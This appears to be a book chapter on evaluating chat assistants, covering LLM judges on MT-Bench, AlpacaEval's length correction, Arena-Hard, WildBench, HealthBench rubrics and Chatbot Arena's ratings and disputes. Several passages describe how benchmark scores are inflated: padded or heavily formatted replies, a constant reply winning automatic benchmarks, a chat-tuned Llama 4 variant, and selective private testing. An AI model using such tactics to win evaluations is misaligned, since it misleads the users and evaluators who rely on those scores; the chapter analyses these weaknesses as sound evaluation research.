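GPT-4 can grade the replies in two ways. In pairwise comparison, it reads two models' replies and picks the better one or calls a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six models to 190 for twenty. In single-answer grading, it gives each reply a mark out of ten, and the model's score is the average over all 160 replies. This requires fewer judgments when there are many models, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences and that the marks may shift if the judge model changes.

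### Agreement with experts

To check GPT-4's verdicts, the researchers had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare replies from six models ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. The table shows how often two judges gave the same verdict when GPT-4 graded replies in pairs.

| Judges | Ties excluded | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert, opening question | 85% | 66% |
| Two experts, opening question | 81% | 63% |
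| GPT-4 and an expert, follow-up | 85% | 66% |
| Two experts, follow-up | 82% | 67% |
| Two judges choosing at random | 50% | 33% |

With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. But excluding ties removes more than a third of the comparisons. On the opening questions, 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and an expert remain. The excluded comparisons include those where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two replies swapped places, which the researchers counted as ties.

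GPT-4's agreement with experts falls from 85% to 66% when ties count. The lower chance level explains only part of the drop, since the same correction for guessing as for MMLU scores gives 70% and 49%. Experts agreed with one another about as often as with GPT-4, so GPT-4 wasn't clearly a worse judge than a graduate student. The two replies were often close enough that any two judges could disagree.

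The average also mixes easy comparisons with hard ones. GPT-4 and the experts almost always agreed when one model was much stronger, but only about 70% of the time when the models had similar win rates. The lower figure applies to someone choosing between two good assistants.

Agreement between GPT-4 and a human judge doesn't guarantee that their verdict is right. A graduate student could easily have approved the reply that got mortgage rates backwards, as GPT-4 did. When an expert's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. The explanations may have pointed out things the experts had missed, or they may have been persuasive because they were well written.

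### MMLU and MT-Bench miss different things

Zheng and colleagues argue that benchmarks such as MMLU "cannot effectively tell the difference" between chat assistants and base models. Their own results for Alpaca and Vicuna allow a test of that claim. Both are LLaMA models with further training, Alpaca on instructions and Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT.

| Model | Further training (tokens) | MMLU | MT-Bench |
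|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Vicuna-7B (selected) | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B (all) | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-13B (all) | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |

The best evidence for the claim is that LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-7B (all) have nearly the same MMLU score, 47.0 and 47.1, but their MT-Bench scores are 2.61 and 6.00. The two benchmarks can also rank assistants in opposite orders. Alpaca-7B scores higher than Vicuna-7B (selected) on MMLU after about the same amount of further training, but 1.4 points lower on MT-Bench.

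But the claim is too strong. The two models that score about 47 on MMLU differ in size, and the larger one's extra knowledge makes up for its lack of conversational training. When model size is held constant, conversational training does change MMLU scores. Training LLaMA-7B on the full set of conversations raised its score from 35.2 to 47.1.

MT-Bench, in turn, measures knowledge poorly. LLaMA-13B beats LLaMA-7B by 12 points on MMLU but scores slightly lower on MT-Bench. The two Alpaca models are 8 points apart on MMLU but score almost the same on MT-Bench. At this level of ability, GPT-4's grades depended far more on how a model had learned to reply than on how much it knew.

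The Vicuna-7B results support the same point. Training on about 3,000 selected conversations more than doubled the MT-Bench score, to 5.95. Training on 77 times as much text added only another 0.05, but raised the MMLU score by almost 10 points. Zheng and colleagues say that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. GPT-4 assigns the MT-Bench scores, and Vicuna had learned from the replies of other OpenAI models. The experts' votes produced similar win rates for the six models they compared, so the preference wasn't GPT-4's alone. The votes don't show whether people also like the style or find the replies more useful.

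Zheng and colleagues don't propose replacing MMLU. They recommend testing models with both kinds of benchmark, and the table supports them.

### How to mislead a judge

The same researchers looked for things other than quality that affect a judge's verdict. To test the effect of position, they ran GPT-3.5 twice on each opening question to get two similar replies, then had a judge compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases and favoured whichever reply came first in 30.0%. Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent in only 23.8% and favoured the first reply in 75.0%. The test is deliberately hard, because people might not be able to separate the replies either, but a fair judge could call a tie in such cases.

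The standard remedy for position bias is to judge every pair of replies in both orders and count a win only if the same reply wins both times, which doubles the number of judgments. Randomizing the order instead takes only one judgment per pair. The errors cancel over many comparisons, although any single judgment may still be wrong.

To test whether the models favored longer answers, the researchers took 23 replies that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded copy in front of the original, so a list of five points became a list of ten that made every point twice. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

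A model judge may also favour its own writing. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges gave it, and Claude v1 gave itself one about 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. Zheng and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive. A proper test would require rewriting one model's reply in another's style without changing its quality, which is hard.

The most surprising weakness was in mathematics, where GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong solution to a problem it could solve when asked separately, apparently because the replies it was grading misled it. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, it passed a wrong answer 14 times out of 20. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut this to 6, though it often copied the mistake it was supposed to catch. Having it solve the problem in a separate run, then showing it that solution while it graded,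 cut the failures to 3. Answer matching goes further by giving the grader the gold answer.

### Are newer judges better?

The problem persists with stronger models. On JudgeBench, a later test in which the judge has to choose between a correct reply and an incorrect one, GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance.

Running a judge repeatedly does not guard against such errors, since it can make the same mistake every time. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, mark 300 replies three times each. LLaMA gave the same mark all three times for 97.3% of the replies, and Qwen for 92.3%. Yet their marks had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average mark of nine people. Both were too generous, LLaMA by 23 points out of 100. The result is a warning to people who use a small local model to save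 money, but it does not show how well a leading model judges, because both judges are far from the best available and the replies came from a version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards.

Changing the judge can also shift every model's score. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared GPT-5.1 as a judge with one adjusted to match physicians' verdicts. GPT-5.1 passed fewer replies from each of the 11 models. A stricter judge can leave the ranking unchanged, but scores from different judges aren't comparable, just as MMLU scores weren't when companies used different scoring rules.

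### AlpacaEval and the price of long replies

Several later benchmarks kept the LLM judge, and each tried to correct a particular fault. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's reply is better than that of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The tested model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

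In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a model could raise that figure. They told models to answer either in as much detail or as concisely as possible. The table gives win rates before and after their correction.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Normal | Normal, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
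| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

One extra sentence in the prompt took GPT-4 Turbo from 50.0% to 64.3% against itself. The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both replies had the same length. It fits this formula to the judge's verdicts:

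P(win) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = θ + φ · tanh(*d*/*s*) + ψγ

θ is the general difference in quality between the two models, *d* is the difference in length between their replies, and *s* is the usual size of such length differences. The tanh function levels off, so the thousandth extra word matters less than the tenth. φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts for this model, and ψγ accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Setting *d* to zero removes the length term and gives the corrected win rate. Suppose two models are equally good, with θ and ψγ both zero, but one writes longer replies, which add 0.6 to z. The correction lowers that model's win rate from 65% to 50%.

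A developer could also cheat in the opposite direction, by cutting a model's replies short whenever it was doing badly. The formula would then attribute the losses to length and restore the points. To prevent this, the researchers limited how large φ could become.

After the length correction, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models and the one from Chatbot Arena's votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, just short of the usual threshold for a statistically significant improvement. The correction is incomplete, since Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points by going into detail. It can also go too far, because a longer reply is sometimes better. If a model adds a warning about a drug interaction and its reply is preferred for that reason, the formula may treat part of the preference as a bias towards length.

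Developers can exploit more than length. A constant reply that ignores the request has also earned high win rates on automatic benchmarks.

### Harder requests from real users

AlpacaEval's instructions are mostly easy. One asks for the capital of Australia, and more than 20 ask for a recipe. Such a test can't separate strong models well, and neither can MT-Bench, which has 80 questions. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) counted the pairs of models whose scores differ by more than their margins of error. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs among 20 leading models.

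Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of model pairs. Its developers started with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English. GPT-4 Turbo checked each remaining prompt for seven qualities, such as being specific, requiring expert knowledge and having several parts. The developers discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities, along with whole topics that had a low average, and drew 500 prompts from the rest. Testing a model costs about $20.

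The filter makes the test better at distinguishing models but less like ordinary conversation. It favours unambiguous prompts, so a request for ideas to regain enthusiasm for an unnamed career would be unlikely to pass. By a later count, coding and debugging make up more than 57% of Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard also omits the second turn that MT-Bench had added.

Arena-Hard's agreement with Chatbot Arena depended heavily on which model judged the answers. The researchers gave each pair of models +1 if both benchmarks confidently ranked them in the same order, −1 if they confidently disagreed, and 0 if either couldn't separate them. The average was 90.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but only 66.7% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than Chatbot Arena's voters did and Anthropic's lower. Combining its judgments with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced this bias and raised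 the agreement slightly, to 91.5%.

Arena-Hard can correct for headings, bold type and lists as well as length. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without the correction, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with the correction.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* from 1,024 requests in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free research chatbot, to get a mix of tasks closer to what people ask for. They tried to keep WildChat's balance of writing, coding, planning and other tasks. Some requests include up to four earlier turns of the conversation. In one, the user wants a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words on the effects of the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history. The researchers dropped requests that all three of their screening models rated easy, so WildBench is still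 harder than everyday use.

WildBench's main change to the grading is a checklist of five to ten questions for each request. For one essay request, the judge checks, among other things, whether the essay exceeds 1,200 words and whether it mentions the role of young people. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted the checklists, and people reviewed them. WildBench also has a simpler rule for length than AlpacaEval's formula. If the winning reply is only slightly better and is longer by more than a set number of characters, the result becomes a tie.

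Checklists helped only a little by the researchers' main measure, which was correlation with Chatbot Arena's ratings on hard English prompts. Across 14 models, the correlation was 0.925 with checklists and 0.905 without them. But three different judges produced very similar rankings, unlike in Arena-Hard, and the checklists may be part of the reason. Specific questions made a far bigger difference in MultiChallenge, where each concerned one detail that the judge would otherwise have missed. A checklist can't help as much with an essay, because when it asks whether the writing is beautiful or clear, the judge still has to decide what counts as either.

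The choice of requests can change which model scores higher. Even after its length correction, AlpacaEval rated an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 above the standard 70-billion-parameter model, at 44.7% to 34.4%. On WildBench, the larger model scored higher, at 60.4 to 53.9. The small model did about as well as the larger one on creative writing and requests for information, which make up much of AlpacaEval, but not on the full range of tasks.

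### Criteria written by physicians

A checklist drafted by language models may miss what an expert would look for. Physicians wrote the grading criteria for HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the tested model writes the next reply in each. *Medmarks* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries took part. The grading draws on more expertise than WildBench's, but the requests are less realistic because a language model wrote most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed.

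Each criterion is worth a set number of points, with negative points for harmful behaviour. GPT-4.1 checks the reply against each criterion in turn, and the score is the points earned divided by the most a reply could earn. In an invented example, a user describes the sudden headache from the medical trial. A reply gets 10 points for telling them to go to an emergency department and 5 for explaining why it is urgent, and loses 8 for suggesting they wait. A reply that tells them to go to an emergency department without explaining why earns 10 of 15 points, or 67%.

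Scoring an answer against separate criteria shows where its points came from, unlike giving it a single mark out of ten. But many criteria still require judgment. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of a criterion too vague to apply unless another judge decides what it means.

Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physician verdicts on 34 widely used criteria. In most cases two physicians had graded the same reply, and they disagreed in 22.5% of all cases. Chance could explain much of their agreement, because 77% of the verdicts were passes, and two physicians who passed replies at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement, was a little below 0.4. GPT-4.1 agreed with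 the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but their limited agreement makes this a low standard to meet.

The physicians' disagreement had no simple cause that could be removed. The choice of criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, and discarding the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians changed the overall rate by less than a tenth of a point. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but real uncertainty in medical knowledge made no difference. Physicians disagreed most often, 30% of the time, about whether the assistant had properly sought context before answering.

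Another problem is that a reply can contain a mistake nobody thought to write a criterion for. If the reply about the headache also recommended a hundred times the normal dose of a painkiller, it would still earn 67%, because none of the three criteria mentions doses. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They took replies by OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or a missed drug interaction, without changing the rest. Clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

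The damaged replies often got the same score as the originals on HealthBench, on a newer version of it for clinicians, and on a third medical benchmark. Criteria worked best when they named a specific fact to check. In a separate experiment with pairs of correct and false answers, removing the fact-checking criteria raised the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%.

Adding criteria for known types of error helped, and so did having a program look up the facts, but both methods also flagged some of the original replies. Some of those flags may have been correct, since the original replies could contain mistakes too. These weaknesses matter beyond testing because developers have begun to use such criteria to train models. Farrow and colleagues cite evidence that this can make replies more complete but less accurate.

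The newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that the benchmark's standard score is adjusted for length. Physicians wrote the criteria, but long replies still needed a correction, perhaps because a reply that mentions more things has more chances to meet a criterion.

### Physicians as judges

In June 2026 a study in *Nature Medicine* compared exam questions, HealthBench and physicians' judgments on the same models. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, tested three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) against two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study and the dispute that followed.

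The study's first version used 500 questions from HealthBench and MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark, and a panel of three AI models assessed the answers. The journal's reviewers objected that general models had trained on the answers to these public questions, which could also bias the AI judges in those models' favour. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Twelve physicians rated the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, three to each answer, without knowing which system had written it.

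The general models won on all three sets of questions. The exam questions and the physicians favoured the same group, which supports the defence of static tests, but only weakly, because one comparison between two groups of systems could produce that agreement by luck. Physicians can also be swayed by the same things as an LLM judge. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the study, pointed out that general models write more fluently and conversationally, which would help them in an overall ranking.

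Both companies rejected the result. UpToDate complained that the sample was small, that others couldn't reproduce the result, and that the physicians had no rigorous standard of correct answers to grade against. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they had sought access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann stood by the study and said the team had followed the disclosure rules.

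A later preprint with a similar design found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models. None of its authors worked for OpenEvidence, but the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers. The two studies, both with blinded physicians, reached opposite conclusions, and neither measured patient outcomes. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and asks a general model for a second opinion on difficult cases.

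## What do the votes in Chatbot Arena measure?

Physicians are expensive judges, so a study can afford only a few of them, but Chatbot Arena lets anyone judge. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023, and it is now called Arena. A visitor types any request and gets replies from two unnamed models, side by side. After continuing the conversation with both if they wish, the visitor votes for the better one, calls a tie or marks both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote and discards any vote cast once the visitor knows them. It picks two new models after every vote.

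This procedure deals with most of the complaints about static benchmarks, because people bring their own requests and read the full replies that the models write. But long conversations are still rare. The 243,000 conversations that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns.

### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because it depends on which opponents the model met. Chiang and colleagues instead use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. It gives each model a strength *s*, and the chance that model A beats model B is A's share of their combined strength:

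P(A beats B) = *s*_A/(*s*_A + *s*_B)

Leaderboards usually express strength as a rating *R* on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength, so *s* = 10^(*R*/400). Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by *s*_A gives:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

If model A leads model B by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes. If A leads by only 20 points, the power is 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so A should win 53% of the votes and lose 47%.

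A program finds the ratings by searching for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that voters have never compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction. For the same reason, a rating shows how a model compares with the others but not whether its replies are any good.

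Chiang and colleagues designed the site to favour pairs of models for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most, and to reweight the votes to correct for the uneven sampling. In a simulation based on real votes, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates against each other to a set precision, compared with 6,800 when pairs were chosen at random. The reduction was much smaller for the ratings, from 17,200 votes to 16,400.

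Each rating also has a confidence interval. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share a rank. Small leads take many votes to confirm. In direct contests without ties, the 95% margin of error falls below a 100-point lead after about 50 votes, and below a 20-point lead after about 1,200.

### What can a voter notice?

Voters know what they wanted, which gives them a big advantage over any outside judge. For example, only the person who asked for a birthday poem for their sister can tell whether it sounds right for her.

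Chatbot Arena voters may struggle to judge whether a reply is factually correct, since people often ask about things they don't know. They also vote soon after reading the replies, so their votes can't reflect the results of following any advice.

Chiang and colleagues tested how much voters miss. They took a random sample of contests between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had Berkeley graduate students judge the replies again. The students didn't know which model had written which reply, and they spent three to five minutes on each pair, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with one another in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

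The agreement between voters and students is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4 Turbo won so often that they would have agreed on roughly 67% to 75% of the contests by chance, leaving ties aside. Voters also judged the weaker models less harshly than the students did, so in this sample they picked the right winner but understated its lead. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the wins against Llama 2, while the two students who checked the facts gave it 89.4% and 86.9%. On the rating scale, the voters' figure corresponds to a lead of about 250 points, and the students' figures to leads of 330 to 370.

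*Style Over Substance* (2025) found a similar weakness in an experiment with flawed answers. Those with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities made LLM judges better at catching errors but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings.

A rating also depends on what visitors ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the contests about programming games in Python but only 53.3% of those about film recommendations. As differences in rating, those results would be leads of almost 600 points and 23 points. Thirty prompts give only a rough estimate, but someone who wants film recommendations may gain little from a model whose high rating comes from programmers' votes.

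Some people vote carelessly, too. Chiang and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing each visitor's votes with everyone else's on the same pairs of models. They tested the method on 25 ordinary users and 25 whose prompts were meaningless or repetitive, such as "hi" typed 100 times. At one setting, it missed 12 of the 25 bad users and wrongly flagged one of the ordinary ones.

### Stricter voters, much the same order

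The button for marking both replies as bad comes closest to recording whether a user was satisfied. Voters should press it when neither reply is acceptable to them. If people come to expect more, they will press it more often, even if the models stay the same.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this effect in 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models with fixed versions, so any change had to come from the voters, their requests or the website. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among 14 pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose in every pair, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

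The rise remained when the researchers controlled for language, subject and seven tags describing each prompt's difficulty, so harder requests alone don't seem to explain it. It also appeared when they compared the same voter's judgments of the same pair of models over time, though they identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Newcomers in 2024 were also stricter from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023, which suggests that people had raised their standards by using AI elsewhere.

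In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of votes with a clear winner showed no trend. This is good evidence that Chiang and colleagues were right to ask voters to compare two replies instead of giving marks out of ten, which would have drifted as people became harder to please.

A ranking compares models with each other but doesn't show whether voters find their replies good enough. By the ratings, a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have beaten a typical one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet voters marked both replies as bad in 20.6% of all contests at the end of that period, compared with 19.4% at the start.

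### Length, headings and cheerfulness

In the summer of 2024, some small models ranked surprisingly high on Arena. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, suspected that voters were rewarding long replies and heavy formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction called style control, which adds four measures of style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = β_A − β_B + γ₁*x*₁ + γ₂*x*₂ + γ₃*x*₃ + γ₄*x*₄

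The βs are still the models' strengths, but now with the effect of style removed. The *x*s are the differences between the two replies in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the γs measure how strongly each difference sways voters in general. LMSYS divides each difference by the two replies' total, so twenty extra tokens count for much more when the replies have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. AlpacaEval's correction is similar, but it estimates the effect of length separately for each model.

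Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. If *x* is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of votes against a reply from an equally strong model, an advantage worth about 43 rating points. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long replies tend to contain more lists.

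The correction changed many ranks. "Hard prompts" in the table are a subset of more demanding requests.

| Model | All prompts | All prompts, style controlled | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, style controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
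| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had shared sixth place with much larger ones but fell well behind them after the rankings were adjusted for style. The top model kept its place, so style didn't fully explain the rankings.

LMSYS acknowledges that the method can't fully separate style from substance. Like AlpacaEval's correction, it can penalise a reply that is longer for a good reason, such as working through a maths problem step by step. A cleaner test would show voters the same content at randomly chosen lengths, and LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

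The operators later added emojis and tone to the formula. A Gemini model sorted replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. According to Arena, very positive replies won 64% of contests against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them. With tone and emojis in the formula, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell.

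### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. In its announcement, Meta praised the performance of one of them, Maverick, relative to its cost and reported a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena. Meta said the score came from an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was not the version people could download.

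After users began to ask questions, LMArena said in a statement on 8 April that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as LMArena expected, and should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted at length in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted replies in these contests, with frequent emoticons.

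Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. So despite that headline, Meta seems to have exploited a gap in the rules rather than broken a rule.

LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd, according to a user's post that appears in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Voters had preferred the experimental version's replies without knowing which model wrote them, so the fall doesn't show that it was a bad assistant. But tuning for conversation had raised the model's rank by dozens of places, and developers who chose Llama 4 for its score got a version that voters liked much less.

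### Testing in private

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rules favoured a few large companies. They examined data on two million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. Many of them work at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that voters seemed to see one of these models less often than its commercial rivals.

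Singh and colleagues complained mainly about private testing. A developer could enter unreleased models under code names, see their ratings and publish only the rating of the model it chose to release. They counted 27 such models from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories. Meta tested its 27 shortly before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the highest of several ratings inflates the result on average, even if the models are equally good, because each rating includes some luck. Singh and colleagues showed this on Chatbot Arena by entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

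They also found that some developers received far more data than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, whereas 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Developers that run their own models for the site see every prompt those models receive, but developers whose models run on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from their contests.

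Chatbot Arena prompts are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A public site with new visitors every day is therefore less protected from contamination than it seems.

Singh and colleagues measured how much Arena data could improve a small model by training three copies of it on data with different shares of Arena conversations. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, the set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging their replies against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

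| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the model got better at this kind of test without improving generally. The training may instead have taught the model to answer the kind of request people make, which MMLU doesn't measure. Training Vicuna on a small set of conversations similarly produced a large gain on MT-Bench. To decide between the two interpretations, researchers would need a third test of helpfulness, with users and prompts from another source.

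Singh and colleagues also criticised how the site retires models. They found that it had almost stopped sampling 205 of the 243 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley-Terry calculation uses models' results against shared opponents to estimate how they would do against each other, and it assumes that all the contests test the same thing. But Arena's mix of requests changed over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that the site retired before the change keeps a rating based on the old mix, and its old results still affect the ratings of the models it played.

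### The operators' reply

In response, Arena's operators say they published their policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer may enter as many models as the site has room for, and that large laboratories enter more because they build more. The operators had helped Cohere itself test nine. They also say they deliberately show the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

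The two sides barely disagree on the share of data that goes to open models. The reply puts it at 40.9% and says the researchers wrongly claimed 8.8%. But the paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for other downloadable models gives 38.6%.

The operators had a stronger case on how much private testing raises a rating. Singh and colleagues' simulation put the gain at about 50 points for 20 versions, but another passage of their paper gives about 100 points for only ten, and both figures can't be right for the same simulation. The operators replied that any such figure depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation supports that order of magnitude. If 50 identical models received 3,000 votes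 each, chance would scatter their ratings by about 6 points, and the highest would be about 14 points too high.

The reply is also right that the ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge instead of voters. But overlapping intervals don't refute the argument about selection, because a developer who picks the highest score benefits from chance differences like these.

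New votes can remove that luck, but the developer keeps the advantage of having tried 27 versions and chosen the one that voters liked best. LMArena considered this a benefit. In a statement quoted by The Logic, it said that such testing helps developers find the version "our community likes best". Someone who wants a pleasant chat partner might agree. Willison thought the reply missed the most interesting point, which is that developers could submit dozens of models and hide the results of all but one. Those hidden results would have shown how often a company's attempts fail.

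Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, limit each developer to about three private models at a time, and list every model it retires. The operators agreed to mark retired models and to label some scores as provisional. Their later policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, states that all developers may test several versions before release, and it still allows those results to be shared privately.

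Arena's rules have since become stricter about which model a score belongs to. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer to confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. Under rules updated in April 2026, Arena marks a pre-release score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive (Arena, 2026). A developer can't stop the testing of a public model once it begins. Under these rules, Arena would have caught the Maverick substitution, but a company can still tune the model it releases to please voters.

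### From research project to company

The site's operators formed a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the following month. LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million in January and shortened its name to Arena later that month. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that it raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Arena (2026) counts more than ten million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so the ratings come from the minority of occasions when users voted.

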